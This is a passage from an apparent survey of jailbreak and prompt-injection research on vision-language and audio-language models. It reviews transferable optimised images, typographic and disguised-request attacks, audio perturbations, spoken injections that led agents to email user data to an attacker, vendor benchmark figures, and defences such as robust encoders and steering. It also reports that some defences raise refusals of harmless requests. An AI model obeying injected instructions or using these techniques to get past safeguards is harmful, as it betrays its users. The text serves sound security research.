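*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested the first option on more than 40 open models. Most came from Prismatic, a collection of models with a common design but different encoders, language models, training data or training procedures. The researchers could therefore compare models that differed in only one respect to see what transfer depends on.

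They looked for *universal* jailbreaks, which are single images that make a model help with many different harmful requests. They paired each request $q_n$ with a harmful answer $y_n$ and searched for the image *x* that made those answers most likely across a set of models:

$$\min_x\sum_m\sum_n L_m(x,q_n,y_n)$$

Here $L_m$ is the loss defined earlier, computed on model *m*. The search had no perturbation budget, so the image could look like anything. The researchers then tested it on other models, and Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and how useful their answers were.

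The search for an attack image always succeeded in fewer than 500 steps on the model it used, whether or not the language model had had safety training. But when the researchers attacked 30 models one at a time, none of the images worked on any other model, even one that shared an encoder or a language model with the attacked model.

Attacking several models at once often improves transfer, so Schaeffer and colleagues also optimised images against three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it, whereas Zou and colleagues' text suffixes had transferred to GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that a search over images has so many more candidates than a search over text suffixes that it can jailbreak eight models without finding a weakness that other models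 share.

### Exceptions among close relatives

Attacks transferred only between nearly identical models. In one test, four models started with the same encoder, language model and projector weights, and their training data overlapped. An image computed on one of them raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model used to compute it.

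An attack image computed on a model after one pass through its training data became less effective as that model was trained further. After three passes, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% that the model scored without an attack.

Schaeffer and colleagues got strong transfer, with the score close to its maximum, by attacking eight close relatives of a target together. No image transferred to one target, which was trained in two stages, as LLaVA was, even though it started with the same encoder and language model as the others. The other models' projectors and language models were trained together from the start. The researchers infer that the connection between encoder and language model strongly affects transfer. One model is limited evidence for this, but the result fits the idea that a jailbreak image exploits the route through a particular projector into a particular language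 model.

These results are reassuring for a company that trains its own model from scratch, because attackers are unlikely to have eight closely related models. A company that lightly fine-tunes an open model and keeps the result private has less protection, since anyone can download the original.

Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim transferable attacks don't exist. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated ones.

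### Better transfer in 2026

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that one image computed on a single open model raised the average attack success rate on five other open models from 41% to 71% on one set of requests, from 6% to 52% on a second and from 35% to 58.5% on a third. On three small commercial models, the same image raised the average from 20% to 32%.

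The averages for open models include some gains that have little to do with the image. LLaVA-1.6 complied with 80% of the first set without any attack. On the second set, the wording that accompanied the image raised LLaVA's rate from 21% to 91% on its own, and adding the image raised it only to 93%. Better-defended models give more convincing evidence of transfer. With the same wording and no image, Qwen2.5-VL complied with 0.4% of the second set and GLM-4.1V with 2%. Adding the image raised these rates to 36% and 30%, so it clearly transferred, and the failures of 2024 were at least partly due to the limits of the attacks available then.

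The commercial results are much weaker. The rate rose from 26% to 39% for GPT-4.1-nano, from 28% to 42% for Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and from 6% to 16% for Claude 3 Haiku. With about 50 requests per model, the increase for any one of them could be chance, although it's less likely that all three are. The researchers also left out the most harmful requests. All three models are the small, inexpensive versions in their families, and Cui and colleagues found that attacks on open Qwen models generally transferred less well to larger ones. The same image may therefore not work on a large frontier model.

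### What a shared encoder puts at risk

Many open models use the same few public encoders, so one image might be able to attack them all. Schaeffer and colleagues found no sign of this for jailbreaks, which make a model produce output that its rules forbid. Their finding may not apply to attacks that only change what a model recognizes in an image.

Suppose two models use identical frozen copies of CLIP and resize pictures in the same way. An altered photograph of a dog will produce the same encoder vectors in both. If those vectors closely resemble the ones CLIP produces for a lamp, each projector will give its language model roughly what it would give for a lamp, because it was trained to translate CLIP's normal output. Both models should report a lamp, even if their language models are unrelated.

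A jailbreak depends on a model's projector and language model as well as its encoder. The language model has learned to refuse harmful requests, and the image has to overcome that training through the projector. Two models can interpret the same vectors as "lamp" and still differ in which unusual vectors lead to a harmful answer. This would explain why Schaeffer and colleagues saw no benefit from shared encoders.

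Direct evidence for the first half of this argument is limited. Zini and colleagues attacked encoders alone, but they didn't test the same image on two models that share an encoder. Fine-tuning the encoder, as PaliGemma's makers did, may also weaken the attack.

Cui and colleagues treat transferable attacks on image recognition as a separate line of research from jailbreaks. They cite a 2025 paper by Zhaoyi Li and others whose title reports a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI doesn't publish these models' encoders, so transfer to them would suggest that different encoders can share weaknesses.

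A model that misreads a picture can do harm without breaking any rule. If a website uses a model to screen uploaded photographs, an attacker only has to make the model misdescribe a banned picture to get it through. Secret weights therefore seem to protect less against this kind of attack than against jailbreaks.

### Words in the picture

The second option includes the typographic attack, which requires no weights and no search and can work on any model that reads text in images well. When the text consists of a stranger's instructions to the model, the attack is an *image-borne prompt injection*. For example, an assistant might receive a screenshot of a web page that contains, in small print, an instruction to forward the user's email.

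Typographic images can also serve as jailbreaks. The user writes a forbidden request in a picture instead of in the prompt, hoping that safety training based mostly on text won't cover it.

*Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of jailbreak with 1,900 prompts on seven frontier models. Only four received images: GPT-4o, GLM-4.5V and two versions of Meta's Llama 4. The other three received sound. The requests covered general harmful content, child sexual exploitation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

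The requests rarely succeeded as plain text. When the researchers moved part or all of a request into an image, the attack success rate on Meta's Llama 4 models rose to as much as 89% for the weapons category and 40.8% for general harmful content, but reached only 3–9% for child sexual exploitation. GLM-4.5V and GPT-4o were much more resistant, with success rates peaking at 17–24% in the weapons category.

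Kumar and colleagues compared the images with the original requests in plain text, but the image versions also rephrased the requests or split them up. Their results therefore don't show how much of the increase came from using images and how much from changing the requests. They also used GPT-4.1 alone to classify which answers counted as successes.

### Harmful meaning without harmful words

Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, tried to separate the effect of using an image from the effect of disguising the request. They disguised harmful requests in pictures, using a code, two kinds of substitution and a riddle, and sent the pictures to six frontier models. For each kind of attack, they also built a text version with the same sort of disguise.

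Three models judged every answer, and the researchers counted only full and useful compliance as success. The code and substitution attacks succeeded if any of five attempts did, and the riddles if any of several combinations did. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, for three of the four attacks.

| Model | Code: text | Code: image | Object substitution: text | Object substitution: image | Riddle: text | Riddle: image |
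|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7 | 40.9 | 8.1 | 4.1 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 16.9 | 11.5 | 24.5 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 | 97.5 | 58.8 | 52.0 | 67.9 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1 | 14.5 | 19.0 | 45.6 | not reported | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 | 86.2 | 29.5 | 35.6 | 51.6 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9 | 87.4 | 39.0 | 41.1 | 62.3 | 38.4 |

Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text doesn't automatically extend to the same intent expressed in pictures. Claude Haiku 4.5 is their best example, since the coded request succeeded almost four times as often in pictures as in text. Gemini 3.1 Pro shows a similar gap for object substitution. But across all four attacks, the image version succeeded more often in only 11 of 23 comparisons, and it succeeded less often in every comparison of riddles. So for most of these models, disguising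 the request seems to matter more than whether it is in pictures or text.

The visual riddles may have failed because the models couldn't solve them. Azulay and colleagues found that models misunderstood the visual riddles more often than the written ones, and they warn that such attacks could become more effective as models get better at interpreting images. Their results show no simple trend in that direction. The visual code succeeded 97.5% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 14.5% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, but substituting words within an image succeeded more often against Pro (48.6%) than against Flash (32.8%).

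These figures also cover requests of very different severity. In one successful attack on GPT-5.2, the model listed tools for collecting email addresses from websites. The study tested the models without an added filter on their answers. A small filter flagged most of the harmful answers that the visual code produced, so a deployed product with such a filter could block more harmful answers than the table suggests.

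### What companies report about prompt injection

Jailbreak tests are a poor guide to prompt injection, where the model may have no reason to refuse because the request, such as forwarding an email, is a normal task for an assistant. The best public data on deployed systems come from the developers' own safety documents, which rarely report image and text attacks separately.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, comes closest. It reports separate results for computer use, where the model operates a graphical interface and normally sees the screen as an image. It also describes a set of browser attacks that the model encounters "via screenshots or page reads", but it gives no figure for images alone.

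| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts | Without injection safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, computer use | 15 per attack target | 4.1% chance of at least one success | not reported |
| Adaptive attacker, computer use | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Browser attacks | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | none |

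The safeguards in the computer-use test are detectors that check incoming material for injected instructions. The browser test adds a classifier that can block dangerous actions. The runs without these safeguards still used Anthropic's ordinary misuse classifiers, which sometimes pass a request to an older model. Of the 29 successful browser attacks, 21 came in sessions where they had done so. Anthropic's browser product always runs the detectors, so the 2.64% figure doesn't describe a product customers can use.

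Computer use was the most vulnerable of the three areas in the Gray Swan benchmark. The attack success rates were 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tools. Malicious instructions may be harder to recognise on a screen, but the tasks and attacks also differed between areas, so the image channel may not be the cause.

The benchmark also shows how often written attacks transfer from one model to another. Gray Swan, a security company, collected attacks from public competitions and kept 1,804 that worked on many models. Across all three areas, Fable 5.1 had a 1.0% chance of failing within 15 attempts. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a 9.2% chance, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested these models through their public interfaces, which may have their own safeguards.

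Anthropic's models have quickly become more resistant to attacks in graphical interfaces. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that such attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These last two figures match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios. Anthropic again used 14 scenarios for Fable 5.1, and the attacker succeeded in two.

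But the attacker may have become too weak for the newer model. In coding tasks, Anthropic also tested a stronger version of the same attacker, and the success rate against Fable 5.1 without injection safeguards rose from 9.3% to 56.9% of attempts. All the stronger attacker's successes were against the older model that answers when a classifier intervenes. Anthropic reports no test of the stronger attacker on screens. It has since released a successor (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the September figures no longer describe its newest model.

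OpenAI's figures are less specific. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates from August 2026 of 2.94% to 3.77% across the three versions of GPT-5.6 for instructions hidden in material the models processed. That material could include emails, web pages, uploaded files, code and tool output, and the averages don't show how many attacks arrived as images. OpenAI covers vision and prompt injection in separate parts of its document.

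A mid-2026 VentureBeat comparison found no published prompt injection results for Google's Gemini 3 models. OpenAI had published results for one setting and Anthropic for four. The 9.2% figure for Gemini 3.7 Flash comes from a competitor's document and covers all the benchmark's areas together.

### Comparing computed images with written words

Cui and colleagues' experiments allow a direct comparison for jailbreaks. They tested their optimised image against FigStep, an older typographic attack that writes the request in the picture, on the same models and the same 315 requests. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

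| Model | No attack | Written words | Optimised image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 22.9 | 69.5 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.3 | 54.0 | 60.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 80.3 | 47.9 | 88.3 |
| Kimi-VL | 39.4 | 73.0 | 67.9 |
| GLM-4.1V | 46.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 |

The optimised image has a higher average than FigStep, at 71.1% compared with 66.5%, but only because LLaVA-1.6 complied less often when it had to read the request from a picture. Without LLaVA-1.6, FigStep leads by 71.2% to 66.7%. The same optimised image works for every request, whereas FigStep needs a new picture each time, though putting words in a picture takes almost no skill.

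The two options differ more on commercial models. In Azulay and colleagues' tests, FigStep succeeded in 45.9% of cases against Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 3.8% against GPT-5.2. The best transfer result above for optimised jailbreak images is an average gain of 12 percentage points on three small models. On present evidence, readable words and implied meaning are the greater threat to deployed systems, both as jailbreaks and prompt injections. Optimised images may be the greater threat when the attacker only wants the model to misreport what a picture shows.

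Prompt injection can do harm even when it rarely works, because one page or email can reach many assistants. In Anthropic's computer-use test, injected instructions worked 0.07% of the time. At that rate, if 10,000 assistants read an injected instruction, about seven would follow it. A real attacker would probably succeed less often, since Anthropic's attacker could practise on the test scenarios. But the real attacker wouldn't need to know which model each assistant used.

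## Does sound behave like images?

A recording of someone speaking captures their words, tone, accent and speed, as well as the echo of the room and any background noise. How much of this reaches the language model depends on the system's design.

### A transcript is a very narrow channel

In older voice assistants, a speech recogniser gives the language model only a transcript. Newer *end-to-end* models process the sound itself, much as the models above process pictures. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three designs: some models project the audio encoder's vectors into the language model, some use a discrete tokenizer, and some combine the two.

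Ten seconds of speech contain about 25 words, or roughly 500 bits as text tokens. The recording, at 16,000 samples per second and 16 bits per sample, has 2.56 million bits, about 5,000 times as many. A transcript is therefore a far narrower bottleneck than even Chameleon's image codes. It removes tone and accent, so it blocks any attack on the language model that depends on how a request sounds.

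An attacker can still change the words that a speech recogniser passes to the language model. Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that someone with a recogniser's weights can make it transcribe audio as a chosen phrase, as Ziv, Lapid and Sipper recount in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025). The language model would then treat the phrase as the user's words. To jailbreak the model, the attacker would still need a phrase that would work if typed.

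An end-to-end model gives the attacker more freedom. Ten seconds of sound contain 160,000 samples, slightly more than the 150,528 values in a 224×224 image, and longer recordings contain more. Many tiny coordinated changes can therefore add up as they do in an image.

### One perturbation for many speakers

Ziv and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba that uses the encoder from OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper. Their attacker has the encoder's weights but no access to the language model or its instructions. A company that connects a public encoder to a private language model would face this kind of attacker.

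The attack is *universal* in the sense that one perturbation works on many recordings, including speakers and accents the attacker has never heard. (Schaeffer and colleagues used the word for one image that works with many requests.) The attacker can therefore prepare the perturbation before knowing what anyone will say, though each target phrase needs its own. Ziv and colleagues tested three phrases on 1,000 recordings from each of three collections:

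| Recordings | "Hey Qwen" | "Unlock the door" | "I will delete your data" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone-style speech, three accents | 78.1% | 97.7% | 92.0% |
| Audiobook speech | 79.4% | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| One-second words | 61.0% | 85.5% | 93.6% |
| Average | 72.8% | 92.6% | 91.5% |

An attack counted as successful if the model's transcription matched the target phrase exactly, with some alternative spellings allowed for "Hey Qwen". Random noise of the same size never succeeded. The results show that the model can be made to transcribe almost any audio as the attacker's command, but not that an assistant would then carry out a command such as unlocking a door.

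These rates are much higher than the 2–46% that Zini and colleagues got when they attacked image encoders alone and aimed for a particular description. The lack of a single correct description for a picture may explain much of the gap. Whisper's encoder learned to represent spoken words, so imitating its encoding of a command may be enough to get the command transcribed.

The evidence that people wouldn't notice the perturbation is weak. Ziv and colleagues limited the change in each sample to 0.02, on a scale from −1 to 1, and showed that a plot of the recording's frequencies looked nearly the same afterwards. They didn't ask anyone to listen, and they cite research that found simple measures of distortion to be poor predictors of what people hear. A fixed limit stays the same however loud the recording is, so a hiss that speech would cover may be obvious in a pause.

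### Testing the risk of a shared encoder

Ziv and colleagues attacked only one model, so they couldn't show that the same sound would fool another product with the same encoder. The image studies above didn't test this directly either. Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer (2026) tested it in *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio*, using CLAP, a family of public encoders that match sounds to descriptions, as CLIP does for pictures.

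The attacks were computed on four public CLAP encoders and then tried on other groups' models without querying those models first. One attack adds a small perturbation to an existing recording. The other generates a new recording of the same kind of sound, such as a different gunshot, that CLAP misidentifies. The table gives results for a collection of everyday sounds in 50 classes. "Any error" is the share of previously correct answers that became wrong, and "chosen class" is the share of all attacks that produced the class the attacker chose.

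| Target model | Its encoder | Perturbation: any error | Perturbation: chosen class | New recording: any error | New recording: chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 1 | Unaltered public CLAP | 71.2% | 26.5% | 88.0% | 45.4% |
| Pengi | Fine-tuned CLAP | 49.8% | 14.3% | 86.2% | 31.8% |
| Audio Flamingo 2 | Separately trained CLAP | 18.3% | 3.3% | 69.2% | 8.2% |

A shared encoder exposes otherwise unrelated models to the same altered sound, and perturbations work less well as the encoders become less alike. The three models also differ in other ways, so differences between their encoders may not explain the whole decline. In a separate test, Torp and colleagues fine-tuned a public CLAP encoder for 20 passes through a dataset, and the attacks became only slightly less effective.

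The new recordings transfer better, but it is less certain that they still sound as intended. Two other audio models checked them, and a recording passed if either model was at least 90% confident. The study tests environmental sounds but not speech recognition.

### Instructions hidden in a recording

Sound can also carry prompt injections. A user might ask an assistant to summarise a meeting recording that a stranger has altered. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the model's weights and can change the recording, but doesn't know what the user will ask. They disguised their changes as natural reverberation. Across 13 open models and six kinds of misbehaviour, average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% on user requests the attack had not been optimised for.

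The attack worked on all 13 models, including those with discrete audio tokens. As with images, rounding to a fixed list of codes doesn't reliably stop an attacker who can approximate the rounding step. Audio computed on the researchers' own machines also made commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure take unauthorised actions, including emailing user information to the attacker. Both companies publish models closely related to their commercial ones, so the result is consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that image jailbreaks transfer between closely related models.

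The attacker can also put ordinary speech into a recording, which is the closest equivalent of writing words in a picture. In *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026) misled models about what happened in a recording by combining questions that presuppose a sound that isn't there with inserted speech that describes events that never occurred. Their attacks succeeded 79.65% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro and 95.35% on Audio Flamingo 3. Someone who controls only the recording could use the inserted speech but not the misleading questions.

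### Attacks played through the air

The attacks above reached the model as audio files. An attacker who plays a sound near someone's device doesn't need access to any file, but the attack has to work after the sound has passed through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone.

Torp and colleagues played their recordings through a small loudspeaker on a noisy street in Hollywood and inside a car, and re-recorded them with an iPhone. The new recordings still made Audio Flamingo 2 give the attacker's answer in 18–19% of cases, compared with 1.25–11.8% for perturbations. Some of these successes may be due to chance. The model identified only 40–49% of unaltered digital recordings correctly, and one of the two collections has just ten classes, so a wrong answer will sometimes match the attacker's target by accident.

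Speech recognisers are vulnerable too. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports a test of 100 utterances played indoors to a phone facing the loudspeaker. The word error rate (mistakes divided by words spoken) was 7.45% for unaltered speech and 78.23% for attacked speech. The unaltered recordings went through the same loudspeaker and phone, so playback alone can't explain the increase. But the experiment measured damage to the transcript, not whether an attacker could make the recogniser output a particular phrase, which is harder.

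Spoken prompt injections don't need such precision. In *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026), injections that overlapped with harmless speech could still work from 2 to 5 metres away, although distance generally weakened the signal. For some combinations of model and attack, about half the attempts succeeded even with the loudspeaker at 90 degrees to the microphone. These were small tests under selected conditions, and a real attacker would have less control over volume, position and background noise.

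### Changing the wording or the voice

A person can try to jailbreak a model without computing anything, by rewording the request or saying it differently. Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, compared these approaches on ten open models with 100 harmful requests. They also measured how long each attack took, including preparing the audio, and tested two defences. The last three columns give attack success rates, except in the bottom row.

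| Attack | Seconds per request | No defence | VoiceShield filter | Safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request read aloud | 3.3 | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Text jailbreak read aloud | 10.7 | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Role-play | 11.9 | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request among harmless tasks | 11.2 | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Different voices and languages, 20 tries | 74.8 | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
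| Edits such as pitch, echo or noise, 20 tries | 58.5 | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| *Harmless requests refused* | | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

Changing the voice looks like the most effective attack, but it had 20 tries while role-play had one. It also varied the language, since only 283 of the 2,000 recordings were in English and the rest were translations into nine other languages. The models may refuse less reliably in some of those languages, whatever the speaker sounds like. A fairer test of the voice's effect would keep the language fixed and give every attack the same number of tries.

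The best attack also depended on the model. Against Audio Flamingo 3, role-play succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 55% for changes of voice and language. Against Voxtral-Small, role-play succeeded 86% of the time and changes of voice and language 66%.

Feng and colleagues didn't test computed perturbations, but *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) did. Its attacks succeeded in 79.5% of attempts on Qwen2-Audio and 91.7% on LLaMA-Omni. The same requests never succeeded as plain speech or with random noise added. Those rates are higher than any in the table, but they come from different models and requests, and the attacker had the weights. *SPIRIT* also counted an attack as successful when the model agreed to help, even if it then refused. An attacker without the weights would find role-play much easier.

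The 2025 study by Kumar and colleagues at the security company Enkrypt AI tested simple audio edits on three commercial audio models. Requests in the study's weapons category succeeded 25% of the time on GPT-4o-Audio when a synthetic voice read them, and 74% when the researchers added an echo. The echoed requests succeeded 75% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Unlike the study's image attacks, these edits didn't change the wording, so the increase on GPT-4o-Audio is good evidence that the sound itself can affect whether a model refuses.

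For general harmful content, most edits succeeded less than 10% of the time, which fits the modest effect that Feng and colleagues found with similar requests. The models' weak points varied by company and subject. For requests about child sexual exploitation, changing the speed of the recording succeeded 63.3% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the other two models stayed below 25%. The 63.3% figure is based on only about 30 requests. Google and OpenAI have both released newer models since, so the exact rates are out of date.

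### What audio defences cost

VoiceShield, the filter in Feng and colleagues' tests, is a classifier built on Whisper that checks each recording before the model receives it. It took only 0.14 seconds and stopped almost every text jailbreak read aloud, but it did very little against changes of voice and language. The safety instruction, which told the model to answer harmless requests and refuse harmful ones, worked better than VoiceShield against most attacks. Its main drawback was that the models refused almost half of the harmless requests.

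Those harmless requests touch on sensitive subjects, so everyday users would probably see fewer refusals. In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found that one safety prompt raised Qwen2-Audio's refusals of harmless requests from 21.6% to 63.6% when the wording resembled a harmful request, but only from 1.2% to 2.6% on ordinary questions about audio. A developer who tests only ordinary questions could miss the larger increase.

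Developers can't rely on defences borrowed from text or on basic audio processing either. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) reports tests of a text filter, audio compression and two defensive prompts, and concludes that stopping audio jailbreaks requires more effective defences designed for audio.

Lin and colleagues tried to change the model's activations instead. *Steering* adds a fixed vector *v* to the activation *h* at each layer, with α setting the strength:

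$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

In text models, researchers often compute *v* by subtracting the average activation for harmful requests from the average for harmless ones. When Lin and colleagues did this with speech, it usually made the models less safe. They then derived the vector from text by adding "I cannot assist with that" to the written part of harmful spoken requests, measuring the change in activations, and removing the part that overlapped most with activations from harmless requests. The table gives their results on spoken requests from the FigStep collection. The balanced score averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones not refused.

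| Defence | Qwen2-Audio: attack success | Qwen2-Audio: balanced score | Kimi-Audio: attack success | Kimi-Audio: balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 70.2% | 15.6% | 61.4% |
| AdaShield prompt | 30.0% | 69.8% | 0.0% | 52.6% |
| Steering computed from speech | 84.0% | 60.8% | 72.4% | 68.8% |
| Steering computed from text | 10.8% | 79.95% | 10.0% | 88.8% |

The text-derived vector had little effect on general audio ability. Qwen2-Audio's average score rose from 7.43 to 7.53 out of 10, and Kimi-Audio's fell from 7.20 to 7.10. The attack success rates are less precise than they look, because one method identified refusals and another identified successful attacks. Without a defence, Qwen2-Audio was recorded as refusing 62.0% of the harmful requests and complying with 51.6%, so at least 13.6% of its answers counted as both. But this imprecision is too small to explain the gap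 between the two kinds of steering.

Djanibekov and colleagues used activation patching to defend against computed perturbations. They found the units whose activations the perturbation changed most, then replaced those activations with ones from a clean version of the recording. Patching 5% of the units in Qwen2-Audio's language model blocked most attacks and left conversation quality almost unchanged, at 6.80 out of 10 compared with 6.77. The model's word error rate on clear speech rose from 2.64% to 3.15%. Patching the encoder also protected the model, but lowered conversation quality to 6.41 or less.

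These results probably overstate the protection a real system would get. To measure how many attacks the patching stopped, the researchers used the original clean recording, which a defender wouldn't have. They measured the effect on ordinary use with a more realistic substitute, a copy of the incoming recording cleaned by noise-reduction software. The defence also triples the computation needed to run the model.

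Noise reduction alone stopped 99.2% of the attacks, though it lowered conversation quality to 6.28. The success of such a simple step suggests the perturbations were fragile, since the attacker optimised them against the undefended model and didn't try to make them survive noise reduction. Djanibekov and colleagues argue that their defence withstands a strong attacker, by which they mean one that has the model's weights, but an adaptive attacker would also include the noise reduction and patching in the search.

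### Where the comparison with images breaks down

With sound, as with images, an attacker who has the encoder's weights can change what the language model receives. For shared encoders, the evidence is more direct for sound than for images, at least for environmental sounds. There is much less evidence about what happens after the encoder. None of these audio studies used knockouts to find which tokens or attention heads carry sound into the answer, so we don't know whether any audio model has a gate like Chameleon's. The failure of Lin and colleagues' steering vectors is a reason not to assume that methods developed on text or images will work on sound.

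If an assistant needs only the user's words, a developer can transcribe the speech and pass just the transcript to the language model. This discards tone and background sound, and an attacker can still try to change the transcript, but developers have more experience defending text inputs. Images have no good equivalent, because replacing every image with a written caption would discard many of the details people ask image models about.

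## Can the encoder be made robust?

If small changes to a picture barely changed the encoder's vectors, the projector and language model would receive almost the same input with or without an attack. A developer could then protect the whole model by fixing only the encoder. The main method for making the encoder robust is *adversarial training*, or training a network on attacked examples.

### Training against an attacker

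Adversarial training is a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta;x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

θ stands for the network's weights, *x* for an image, *y* for the correct output and *L* for the loss. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. In the outer part, the developer looks for weights that keep the loss low under that perturbation. Training alternates between the two. For each batch of images, the software runs a short attack against the network with its current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.

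Each adjustment makes the previous perturbations outdated, so the software has to compute new ones for every batch. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that this often adds five to ten times the compute of ordinary training.

A short attack also finds only a fairly harmful perturbation, not the worst one. Adversarial training therefore does not guarantee robustness, and a longer or cleverer search may still break the trained network. Much of the disagreement below arises from differences in the strength of the attacks researchers used.

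### A hardened copy of CLIP

Training CLIP took 32 passes through 400 million images, and few groups could afford to repeat that with an attack at every step. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, fine-tuned the existing encoder instead. An earlier method, TeCoA, had trained CLIP to classify attacked ImageNet photographs correctly, but this distorted its vectors for anything outside ImageNet's categories. Their own method, FARE, uses no categories:

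$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x)=\max_{\max_i|z_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon}\lVert\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\rVert_2^2$$

The encoder being trained is φ, and $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ is a frozen copy of the original. The loss is small only if the new encoder maps every image *z* within the budget to nearly the same vector that the original encoder gives the clean image. Since *z* can be the clean image itself, the new encoder must also closely match the original on clean images. The projector and language model already work with those vectors, so a developer can swap in the new encoder without changing anything else. FARE took two passes through ImageNet, which used about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP. Bhagwatkar and colleagues later hardened UniTok's encoder in much the same way.

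In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the swap raised the average score on four captioning and question-answering benchmarks from 1.0 to 26.3 under attack at 4/255, but lowered the average on clean images from 76.2 to 65.0. A version trained at 2/255 scored 71.1 on clean images and 20.1 under attack.

Schlarmann and colleagues also provide some evidence about shared encoders, which the transfer studies above lacked. OpenFlamingo, an open imitation of Flamingo, uses the same CLIP encoder as LLaVA but has a different language model and connects the encoder to it differently. Images computed on OpenFlamingo at 4/255 cut LLaVA's COCO captioning score from 115.5 to 25.5. Images computed on LLaVA cut OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 to 8.3. So one altered image can spoil the captions of two models that share little besides an encoder, although this doesn't show that it could make both write the same caption of an attacker's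 choosing. The images did almost no damage once either model had a FARE encoder. But FARE's weights are also public, so an attacker could compute new images on them.

### Rival versions

*Sim-CLIP* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) replaced FARE's squared distance with cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the vectors. It compares the vectors that the encoder produces, as it trains, for the clean and attacked versions of each picture. An encoder could score perfectly by giving every picture the same vector. To prevent that, the method treats one of the two vectors as a fixed target while it adjusts the other, then swaps their roles.

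This loss has no term that refers to the original CLIP, so Sim-CLIP stays close to it only because training is short and starts from CLIP's weights. The loss also ignores the length of the vectors, which is risky because LLaVA's projector receives them at full length. Schlarmann and colleagues had pointed out the same risk with TeCoA.

Hossain and Imteaj report that Sim-CLIP beats FARE on COCO, scoring 90.3 against 83.5 at 4/255. But their attack seems to have been weak. It left LLaVA with a score of 13.5 when the encoder was ordinary CLIP, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues' attack reduced the score to 3.1 with ordinary CLIP and 40.9 with FARE. Under a stronger attack, described below, FARE scores slightly higher than Sim-CLIP.

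Later refinements have brought small gains. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added a second loss that ties each attacked image to its caption. Under attack at 4/255, LLaVA's average caption score was 32.7 with this method, compared with 30.6 for FARE. On clean images, the average was 80.8, compared with 102.4 for ordinary CLIP, and accuracy on the reading benchmark TextVQA fell from 45.3% to 25.2%.

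### Robust from the start

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (June 2026), Malik, Naseer and Khan argued that these methods can make an encoder only so robust, because they require it to reproduce CLIP's vectors, and CLIP was not trained to resist attacks. They therefore took encoders that other researchers had trained adversarially from scratch on image-text pairs from the web, and trained LLaVA's projector and language model to work with them.

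The evaluation used two attacks. The weaker one runs 100 steps against a single correct caption or answer. The stronger one tries several correct captions or answers in turn, sets aside the images on which the model already fails, and attacks the rest again at higher numerical precision. The table gives results at ε = 8/255. Caption scores are CIDEr multiplied by 100, averaged over COCO and Flickr30k, and question scores are average accuracy on four benchmarks.

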